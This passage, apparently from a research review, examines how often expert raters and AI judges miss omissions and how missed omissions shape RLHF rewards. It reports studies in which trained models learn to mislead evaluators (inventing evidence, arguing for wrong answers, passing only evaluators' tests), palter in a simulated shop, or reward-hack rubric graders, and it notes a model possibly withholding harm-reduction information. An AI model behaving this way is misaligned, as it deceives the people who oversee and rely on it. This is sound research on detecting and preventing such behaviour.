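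The poor match may be partly due to the answer key. GPT-5 produced it, using one clinician-written summary of each case as a guide to what was important. A reviewer who thought a different fact belonged in the summary would get no credit for highlighting it, even with a good reason.

Clinicians did about as well with unsupported statements as with omissions. Without flags, they removed or rewrote 47% of the summary sentences that the source didn't support. This also suggests that experts miss omissions and unsupported statements at similar rates, but the comparison is rough because highlighting a missing sentence and rewriting an unsupported one are different actions. Clinicians may also have rewritten some sentences for style.

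Finding more omissions did not lead to fuller summaries. In GPT-5's check of 70 of the edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. Clinicians may have decided that many of the extra omissions weren't worth adding.

### Radiologists reading reports

Radiologists seem to do somewhat better, on an easier task. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which 12 radiologists each caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions in reports, with an average of 61.8%. The difference between the best and worst readers is again large, at 50 percentage points. The omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the report itself. For example, a missing "no" could make a sentence contradict the conclusion. Leaving out a whole finding usually creates no contradiction, so radiologists would probably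 notice that less often.

*RadMatch* (2026) measures false alarms, which most of these studies do not. Four board-certified radiologists marked errors in radiology reports without knowing which reports contained planted errors. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged only three errors, none of which they considered clinically significant.

Omissions made up 9% of the errors the radiologists logged, and invented findings made up 57%. These shares depend on how many errors of each type the researchers planted, so they don't show that radiologists overlook omissions.

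Experts can judge an error's severity very differently from researchers. In the same experiment, the researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded as insignificant 71% of the invented findings they noticed and logged. A study that recorded only overall ratings might have concluded that the radiologists had missed these errors.

### What experts give as their reasons

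Researchers can learn what experts care about by asking them to explain their choices. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it, which makes them closer to expert raters than the well-educated non-specialists whom Wu and Aji called experts. The 13 experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

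Xu and colleagues then analyzed 50 of these explanations and 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Completeness was a decisive reason in 12 of the experts' explanations and six of the crowd workers'. Experts also mentioned factual accuracy more often, in 36 explanations compared with 20.

The difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in completeness could be. If both groups cited completeness equally often, a gap of 12 to six would still occur more than one time in ten. The experts' explanations were also about three times as long on average, which gave them more room to mention any particular reason. The two groups also judged different questions, with answers from different models, and the WebGPT answers may have differed less in completeness.

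Crowd workers were more likely than experts to cite conciseness and specific detail. Xu and colleagues suggest that these are easier to judge without knowledge of the subject. If so, the groups differ partly in what they notice, since a rater can't cite completeness as a reason without noticing that something is missing. In both groups, the most common decisive reason was that an answer was easy to understand.

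One expert's explanation shows how knowledge of the subject can help a rater notice omissions. The question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes to one that gave a single theory, a difference that a non-expert could have noticed by comparing the answers. But the expert also pointed out that both answers left out genetics, which a rater could not have learned from reading them.

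The expert would have chosen the same answer without that second observation, because the omission counted equally against both. When an expert notices something that both answers lack, only the written explanation records it, not the pairwise comparison.

### Lawyers comparing long documents

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a checklist for a securities offering. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each document at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each level covered six qualities, including completeness.

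For some tasks, the lawyers chose the better of two versions of a document. For others, they scored each version against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. Yang and colleagues checked how well each method recovered the intended order of the three versions. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubric scores averaged 0.150, on a scale where 1 means the intended order and −1 means the reverse.

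These averages make the lawyers look more discerning than they were individually, because pooling many judgments can turn a modest preference into a nearly perfect ranking. The better version won 66.9% of individual comparisons and 54.2% of individual pairs of rubric scores, counting ties as half. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels within a task. If each lawyer independently has a 67% chance of choosing the better version, a majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time.

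Length may explain much of that preference. The better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues had the model write new, longer versions at the lower quality levels. If the excellent version had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the new weaker version would have about 2,800. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 comparisons between the excellent versions and these longer ones. They chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before.

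Yang and colleagues estimated the role of length with a simple model. It assumes that being longer helped the excellent version as much as being shorter later hurt it, and that nothing else changed:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Length is associated with 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point advantage, or about 66%. Everything else accounts for the remaining 7.0 points, or about 34%. This split is a rough estimate, since the 95% confidence interval for the share not associated with length runs from about 6% to 57%.

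The assumption that only the length changed is also doubtful. A model that has to write 2,800 words instead of 1,200 will probably cover more points, so the longer version may have omitted less. Lawyers could have switched to it because they cared about completeness or because they liked length.

The time that lawyers took suggests that many didn't check the documents closely. The median comparison took less than two minutes, but a pair of versions usually had at least 1,800 words in total, judging by the typical differences in length, and that takes about seven minutes to read. Each version appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers could sometimes rely on memory. Still, many probably skimmed, and experts who skim can miss omissions just as other readers can. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may also have saved time with shortcuts such as favoring the longer document.

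The rubric scores don't show that the lawyers noticed omissions either. On about three quarters of the criteria, two versions of different quality got the same score. The weaker versions may have contained most of the points on the list, or the lawyers may not have noticed that some were missing. The instructions also changed all six qualities together, so even a clear preference for the excellent version would not show how heavily the lawyers weighed completeness.

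### When experts disagree about what is missing

Two experts can read the same summary carefully and report different omissions because they disagree about what it should contain. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement while testing software that looks for omissions in summaries of hospital stays. The software learned from past summaries which kinds of information clinicians usually include. It proposed the 10 most likely omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries, and two board-certified clinicians independently decided whether each proposed omission was clinically meaningful.

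Of the 250 proposed omissions, at least one clinician confirmed 141 (5.64 per summary) and both confirmed 71 (2.84 per summary). When one clinician confirmed an omission, the other also did about 67% of the time, compared with roughly 42% if they had decided at random at the same overall rate.

In this test, the software showed the clinicians each missing sentence, along with an AI-written note on how it fitted into the patient's case. Since they didn't have to find the omissions themselves, their disagreement was about whether the missing information mattered.

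How often the clinicians agreed depended on the proposals. Lin and colleagues also tested a version that used a general-purpose language model to judge importance. At least one clinician confirmed 83 of its 250 proposals, but both confirmed only 17. When one clinician confirmed a proposal, the other did so 34% of the time. Perhaps this version proposed fewer obvious omissions and more borderline ones.

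Neither version included control items, such as facts the summary already covered, so nobody knows how often these clinicians would have confirmed a false omission. The explanatory notes may also have made some proposals seem more important than they were.

When one of the crowd workers recruited by Wadhwa and colleagues called an answer incomplete, a second worker agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The clinicians agreed with each other somewhat more often, but they judged single sentences that someone had pointed out to them, which should be easier than judging a whole answer.

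Because of such disagreement, the same performance can produce very different detection rates. Suppose a third clinician reads one of these summaries without help and finds two omissions that the first two had both confirmed. Using the averages, the detection rate is 70% if we count only the omissions that both confirmed, but 35% if we count all those that at least one confirmed.

Bedi and colleagues compared their software with the judgments of two clinicians on 15 records of conversations with patients. The software missed an average of 6.7% of the omissions by one clinician's standard and 21.0% by the other's.

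Experts also leave things out of their own writing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-written drafts that found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes on the same cases without AI, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The paper suggests that the missing items were not very important. The physicians and the model may also tend to overlook the same things, which would make it hard for physicians to notice these omissions in a model's answer.

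The one invented statement in those drafts described procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This correction rate is high, but it is based on a single error that directly contradicted what had happened to the patient.

Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes, drawn from two collections, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that the models rated as important. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of the differences, or about 11 per note. But a good note is shorter than the conversation, and its writer may have left many of those facts out on purpose. Most clinicians would not expect a note, whether their own or a model's, to include everything the patient and doctor said.

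## What do models learn from ratings that miss omissions?

A reward model learns how often raters prefer one kind of answer to another, but not why. If some raters overlook an omission, the reward for including the missing fact shrinks. Including the fact is penalized only if the incomplete answer is more pleasing in some other way and few enough raters notice the gap. Experiments confirm that training can raise ratings without making answers better. But the best-known experiment with human evaluators tested wrong answers rather than incomplete ones, and the closest experiment on answers that were true but selective used simulated raters. Recent models leave a lot out, though the reasons may have little to do with raters.

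### From votes to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which also converts wins into leaderboard ratings. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance P that a rater prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Solving for the difference in rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, P / (1 − P). An even split of votes gives a gap of 0, and a 90% win rate gives ln 9, or 2.20. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the votes as closely as possible.

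Suppose raters compare a complete paracetamol answer with one that reads better but leaves out the daily limit. Raters who notice the gap choose the complete answer 90% of the time. Those who don't notice choose it 45% of the time, because the other one reads better. If 30% of raters notice, the complete answer's share of the votes is

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.585

The reward gap is then ln(0.585 / 0.415), or 0.34, compared with 2.20 if everyone notices. To find the point where the reward disappears, set the complete answer's share to one half, with n as the fraction of raters who notice:

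0.90n + 0.45(1 − n) = 0.50

This gives n = 1/9, or about 11%. If fewer raters notice, the incomplete answer gets the higher reward.

The last two columns of this table show what happens if neither answer reads better, so that raters who miss the gap choose at random.

| Raters who notice | Complete answer wins, other reads better | Reward gap | Complete answer wins, both read equally well | Reward gap |
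|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 2.20 | 90.0% | 2.20 |
| 60% | 72.0% | 0.94 | 74.0% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 58.5% | 0.34 | 62.0% | 0.49 |
| 5% | 47.3% | −0.11 | 52.0% | 0.08 |
| 0% | 45.0% | −0.20 | 50.0% | 0 |

When raters who miss an omission choose at random, their votes cancel out, and the few who notice it still give the complete answer a majority. The signal is weaker, but developers can compensate by collecting more votes. When raters who miss the omission tend to choose the better-written answer, their votes don't cancel out. If the incomplete answer is better written and these votes outweigh those of the raters who notice, collecting more votes only strengthens the reward model's preference for the incomplete answer.

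### How much depends on the invented numbers?

The 11% threshold depends on how strongly raters who miss the omission prefer the incomplete answer's style. If they choose the complete answer only 30% of the time, the threshold rises to 33%. That is above the 27% of planted flaws that OpenAI's labelers found when working alone, although an omission should be easier to notice with a complete answer alongside. If the complete answer reads better, perhaps because it is longer and raters like length, training would favor it even if nobody noticed the omission.

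The threshold also depends on how much the omission matters to raters who notice it. If they choose the complete answer only 60% of the time, a third of raters must notice the missing limit before the complete answer wins most comparisons.

The example also assumes that raters are equally likely to notice every omission, and that the reward model reproduces the vote shares exactly. In practice, raters may nearly always notice an unanswered question and almost never notice a missing drug interaction. A reward model also generalizes across requests. If raters often notice missing dose limits in other answers, it may learn to reward dose limits in general, including where raters missed them. Or it may learn only to reward answers that look thorough.

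### From rewards to answers

In the final stage of RLHF, developers train the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For a choice between two answers, the ideal result of this training is

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts out writing the two answers equally often. With a reward gap of 0.34, it ends up writing the complete answer 97% of the time. With a gap of −0.11, it does so 25% of the time. Strong optimization can therefore turn a slight preference into a consistent habit, whether the preference is right or wrong.

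Real answers differ in many ways at once, so other features can easily outweigh a weak reward for completeness. If rewards for different features add up, any feature that wins more than 58.5% of comparisons when it is the only difference will outweigh the missing limit in the 30% example. A confident tone might be such a feature, and some reward models give lower scores to hedged answers.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

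Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training against imperfect judgments makes a model better at its task or just more convincing. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built on human judgments of similar arguments and once with one built on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because people checking programs tended to write only a few simple tests.

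People then judged outputs from before and after training. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes each to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
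| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, which Wen and colleagues call the false-positive rate. Reduced effort did not cause the increase, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

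After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and made subtler errors of reasoning. The programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others. The researchers did not list omission as a tactic, and the closest they listed was cherry-picking, where the model quoted parts of the passage that supported a wrong answer and left out the rest. The evaluators judged only whether the output was correct, so the experiment couldn't measure whether answers became less complete.

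### A flaw in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the question-answering model was trained on only the first few hundred tokens of each story. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check whether it was right.

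Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories and a newer model, which they prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

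The original authors told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. Simulating this is reasonable, but a reward model that never sees the source is an extreme case. It is like the example above if no rater noticed anything missing and all of them voted on style. The rerun suggests that a model will learn to be correct if its judge can check correctness. It doesn't show whether people would have accepted fewer wrong answers, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. They accept the general argument that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is.

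### True statements that mislead

The experiments in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) come closer to testing omission. They use an imaginary shop where an assistant knows the features of three products, while the shopper sees at most their prices. The shopper asks for a product with a certain feature, decides whether to buy, and rates the assistant. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper and gave the ratings.

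Training on feedback that the rater gave right after the conversation raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of the purchases. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on its price. In the main experiment the average score fell below 0, which is worse than if the shoppers had bought nothing.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues sorted what the trained assistants said into categories, including paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Their example is an assistant that praises a fund's strong past returns but leaves out the caveat that its risks are high. In the shopping task, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF, and unverified claims rose by 55.6%. Paltering also became more harmful. With the other categories held constant, it was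 associated with a drop of 0.49 in the value of a shopper's purchase before training and 0.89 after.

Errors of commission were also a problem, perhaps a bigger one than selective truth. When the assistant had information that the cheapest product lacked the required feature, one model claimed that the product had it 67.9% of the time after training, up from 11.8% before. Paltering was also hard to measure. A language model did the labeling, and when people labeled examples of misleading language for comparison, they agreed with one another only slightly more often than by chance.

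The shop also makes omissions unusually hard to notice. The simulated shopper can't see the features, so it can't know what the assistant left out, while many real raters know something about the subject or can look things up. On two wider sets of scenarios, covering many kinds of assistant and political questions, the same training raised paltering by only 7.9% and 4.1%.

Liang and colleagues then trained assistants on feedback that the simulated rater gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Satisfaction still rose, but this time the real value of the purchases rose too. This is the best evidence here that better-informed ratings change what a model learns to disclose. However, the raters were simulated, and the benefit came from fewer false claims as well as fewer omissions.

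### How often do recent models leave things out?

The study of medical omissions that Reiter cites has since grown. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, with three rating each. A severe omission meant leaving out an action that all three had given the highest possible rating.

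The 76% figure that Reiter gives for omissions comes from an early version of the study. The current version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of those errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system avoided only about a third of that risk.

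Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, measured the completeness of answers to everyday questions. Their test, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question is about what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Each question has a checklist of about 15 items, and a language model marks each item as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. The researchers also tested a version with no photographs and the subject named in the question. The scores below run from −100% to 100%, and contradictions lower them more than omissions do.

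| Model | Items missing | Items contradicted | Score with photograph | Score with subject named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.2% | 4.1% | 58.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.6% | 2.6% | 53.1% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.0% | 4.5% | 42.6% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.3% | 3.4% | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 68.3% | 8.3% | 5.1% | 17.7% |

All 14 models in the test missed far more checklist items than they contradicted, but an adequate answer didn't need every missing item. If a question calls for examples of dishes, the checklist may have one essential item for naming any two of seven dishes and seven optional items, one for each dish. An answer that names two dishes meets the essential item but still misses five optional ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the checklists, which people then revised, so they may favor answers that cover what it would include. The models ranked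 in the same order when Claude Opus 4.8 did the marking, but it used the same checklists.

### Other reasons for leaving things out

Neither GAMUT nor the medical study compares models trained on different ratings, so their high omission rates can't be traced to raters. A model may also leave out a fact because it doesn't know it. GPT-4o scored 22 points higher on GAMUT when the question named the subject of the photograph, so it probably missed many items because it didn't recognize what was pictured. In the medical study, omissions made up a larger share of weaker models' severe errors, as one would expect if those models knew less.

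Lack of knowledge can't explain all the omissions, however. General-purpose models did better when Wu and colleagues added a prompt encouraging complete recommendations in about 200 or 500 words, so they must have been able to supply some of what they had left out. They may have kept their answers short because developers or users generally prefer that, or they may not have interpreted the question as a request for a full treatment plan. Habits learned from human ratings could also produce this result. The clinical tools did worse with the same prompts, perhaps because their developers had already written instructions suited to medical advice.

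A model may also leave out facts it might get wrong, which can be better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 missed more GAMUT items than the older Claude Opus 4.6 (38.6% compared with 32.6%) but contradicted half as many (2.6% compared with 5.2%) and scored higher overall.

Safety rules may also lead models to omit information. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from medical omissions from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on half of one group of ten scenarios, but 4 on a scenario about harm reduction, where the goal is to make a risky activity less dangerous. The other five models scored 1 or 2 on that scenario. This contrast suggests that GPT-5.2 may have been withholding information rather than lacking it, though its score of 4 comes from a single response.

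Some apparent omissions come from the grading. Wu and colleagues' automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor asking a specialist a narrow question may not have wanted.

People also leave things out. In the same study, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. Those who had help often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had just given them. Models trained on human writing could learn to do the same before anyone rates their answers.

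Ordinary preference training may make answers more complete, though the evidence from the 2023 experiment that compared it with separate rewards is mixed. To test whether raters' oversights contribute to omissions, researchers could have two groups of raters compare the same answers, show only one group a list of the missing facts before they choose, and train a copy of the model on each group's choices. If oversights do contribute, the copy trained on the choices of raters who saw the list should omit less.

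### Rewarding completeness directly

Developers can also avoid relying on overall preferences by rewarding each required fact. In rubric-based training, a language model checks each answer against a rubric for that request. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for the paracetamol question gives 5 points for stating a daily maximum, 3 for the wait between doses and 2 for the size of a dose. Version C, which leaves out the maximum, gets 5 out of 10. Version A gets 10, and would still get 10 with three paragraphs of filler added. Version D, which states a dangerous maximum of sixteen tablets, also gets 10 unless the criterion specifies the right number.

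In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions with rubric-based rewards. Either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers during training. Three more capable models then checked the results.

With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply, but the three checkers' scores rose much less and then leveled off. The checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credit on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share they rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

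Many of the graders' mistakes were missed omissions. In about 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving one of two required facts. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer never stated, such as a required qualifier. A model can therefore still earn rewards for content missing from its answers when a checklist and an automated grader replace human raters.

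Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with its own grading criteria. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement. The one trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. These are total scores, so they don't show how much of the gain came from completeness.

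Even training with the stronger grader didn't improve answers in every way. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges comparing answers without it preferred those from before training. The answers improved mostly in completeness and on other criteria based on whether something is present, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. All the judges were language models, so people might have preferred different answers. The decline was correlated with longer answers that made more claims, but the correlation doesn't show that these caused it.

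A plausible explanation is that every criterion in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data had a positive weight, so an extra sentence could raise the reward but never directly lower it. Rubrics can also include criteria with negative weights, which subtract credit for false or irrelevant statements.

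## Do checklists, critiques and AI judges find what raters miss?

Checklists help language models find omissions, but the models still miss most of them. In a 2026 test on medical notes, the best method flagged a little over a third of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged about 6% of the intact ones. Nearly all the evidence concerns language models acting as judges. Few studies have given people a checklist or a critique and counted how many more omissions they found.

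### Checking a list instead of searching for gaps

A rater who is asked whether anything is missing first has to think of what could be missing. A checklist lists those things in advance, so the rater only has to decide whether each one is present.

Suppose a patient tells a doctor that they have had a sore throat for two days, have no fever, and are allergic to penicillin. The doctor recommends fluids and a return visit if swallowing becomes difficult. An AI system writes this note: "Sore throat for two days, no fever. Advised fluids. Return if swallowing becomes difficult." The note seems complete, but checking it against a list of facts from the conversation shows that it omits the penicillin allergy.

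| Fact from the conversation | In the note? |
|---|---|
| Sore throat for two days | Yes |
| No fever | Yes |
| Allergic to penicillin | No |
| Advised to drink fluids | Yes |
| Return if swallowing becomes difficult | Yes |

The list has to come from the conversation, because a list drawn from the note would contain only what the note already says.

### Language models overlook gaps too

Language models are much worse at finding deletions than additions, even when they are given the original text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of missing items a model found with the share of its answers that were right. The best model averaged 71.2%,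 and most averaged below 50%.

Three of the models were also tested on finding inserted lines instead of deleted ones. In poems, all three scored about 99.5% on insertions but 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on deletions.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to other words in the text, because a deleted line leaves no words to relate to. When they marked each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but the markers also showed the models where to look. A judge of ordinary answers couldn't add such markers without already knowing where the gaps were.

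A model that can write code can do this task more easily, by writing a short program that compares the two texts line by line. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a third-party compilation of results, lists a May 2026 system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way. It scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 44.7% on code changes. This method wouldn't help people who rate chatbot answers, because they have no intact copy to compare the answers with.

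Reviewers of answer keys don't have an intact copy to compare against either. In the main answer-key test of *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, each key listed the English words that express a given meaning. The researchers added two wrong words to some keys, removed two right words from others and left the rest correct. Qwen2.5 models then proposed corrections.

| Reviewing model | Added words caught | Removed words recovered | Needless additions per correct key |
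|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| 14 billion parameters | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| 72 billion parameters | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model recovered more of the missing words but also proposed about five times as many needless ones. Some of those may have been good answers, because the researchers used a dictionary that lacks some synonyms as the standard.

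A second type of key avoided this problem. It listed the words that fit a simple rule, such as having a double letter, and the reviewer could see all 15 candidate words. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong words and recovered 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct keys and added words to 54%. Subtracting these error rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

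The subtraction is rather harsh because any word added to a correct key counts as a false alarm, but only the right word added to an incomplete key counts as a detection. A reviewer who added one random word to every key would score far below zero. Both figures have this problem, so the difference between them is more informative than either one alone.

### Eight judges of medical notes

Fox and colleagues, who build commercial evaluation software, tested judges on a task closer to rating. For each of 112 consultations, they prepared a note that contained every fact on a list drawn from the transcript. They then made flawed copies with one change each, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202.

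The judge, a GPT model, read the transcript and a note. The researchers varied three things:

- whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing
- whether it answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10
- whether it judged each note once or eight times

For each of the eight resulting designs, Fox and colleagues measured how often the judge rated a flawed note below the intact version. They counted ties as half, so guessing would score 0.50.

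| Instructions to the judge | Added or altered facts | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Check support only (four designs) | 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Check support and completeness (four designs) | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Four of the eight designs included no question about omissions, so their low scores on missing facts aren't surprising. The other four included one and scored only slightly higher.

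In practice, a judge doesn't have an intact version of the note for comparison. When the judge saw one note at a time, the two yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the intact notes. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be chance.

Rewording the instructions helped a little. The researchers' company had instructed its existing judge not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that rule lowered detection from 16% to 13%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 26%. The false-alarm rate was 12% with all three wordings. Software that automatically rewrites instructions found no wording that worked better on new notes under the same conditions.

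Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by DeLucia and colleagues that found the same weakness. In it, language models performed at or slightly above chance when judging the completeness of medical chatbot answers.

### What listing the facts added

Fox and colleagues then had models list the facts before judging the note. One version has four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
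2. A second model removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge decides whether each fact, of about 38 on average, is in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The other version uses a single request that tells the judge to list the facts, check each one and then score the note. The rewriting software had produced these instructions earlier, but they were of little use until the researchers let the judge reason before answering. This version flags a note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

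| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring design without a list | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Four steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single request found more and cost about a tenth as much ($0.046 per note compared with $0.45). But it returns only a score, while the four-step version identifies the missing fact, which a person can check quickly.

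How often a flag is right also depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The four-step version would flag about 25 of those notes and 24 of the other 900, so about half its flags would be right. The single request would flag about 37 of the notes with omissions and 56 of the others, so about 40% of its flags would be right.

Most of the improvement came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. On a smaller set of notes, giving the judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its success at comparing twins from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for separate verdicts raised it to 0.79.

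The way the software combined those verdicts also affected how many omissions it caught. With about 38 facts on the list, one missing fact lowers the average by less than 3 percentage points, however important it is. On the smaller set, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same false-alarm rate.

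The test may favor this method, because the researchers built the test by listing facts from the transcripts, and the winning methods also list facts from the transcripts. They answer that another fact-listing method, which used different instructions and a different model to write the list, did about as well at comparing twins. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the four-step version and the best design without a list gave different answers. The physician didn't know which answer came from which method, and agreed with the four-step version every time. But the physician is one of the paper's authors, and the researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results.

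### Do newer models or more reasoning close the gap?

More reasoning helps, but unevenly. In *AbsenceBench*, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9% to 69.6%. In the medical study, it raised one judge's success at comparing twins from 0.57 to 0.67 on missing facts, but it added almost nothing when the instructions were more elaborate and included eight worked examples about omissions. Reasoning also improved the judges' results on added and altered facts, so the gap between those flaws and missing facts didn't close.

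Changing the model had a larger effect on the value of the list. When Fox and colleagues used a Gemini model as the judge, a single overall score caught about 20% of the notes with omissions, with false-alarm rates between 1% and 4%. No GPT design without a list did nearly as well. On the smaller set of notes, the four-step version with Gemini caught 22.1% and Gemini's overall score caught 16.5%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A stronger judge may therefore need the list less. Gemini was still much worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. On comparisons of twins, its better design scored 0.68 for missing facts and 0.96 for added or altered ones.

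Models from 2026 have a similar weakness with pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine of them on 452 photographs from which the researchers had removed an essential part of an object. When asked about that part, the models correctly answered 40 to 70% of the time that it wasn't visible. GPT-6.1 Sol managed 47% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 managed 54%, while three people averaged 98%. The question named the part to look for, as a checklist would, so a checklist won't always prevent a model from reporting something that would usually be there but isn't.

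### Why the thresholds failed on real notes

Fox and colleagues also tried their methods on notes from *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial AI scribes, products that write medical notes from recorded consultations. A panel of language models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no fault in another 174.

| Method | Flagged, confirmed omission | Flagged, no confirmed fault |
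|---|---|---|
| Best scoring design without a list | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Four steps | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single request | 85.1% | 44.2% |

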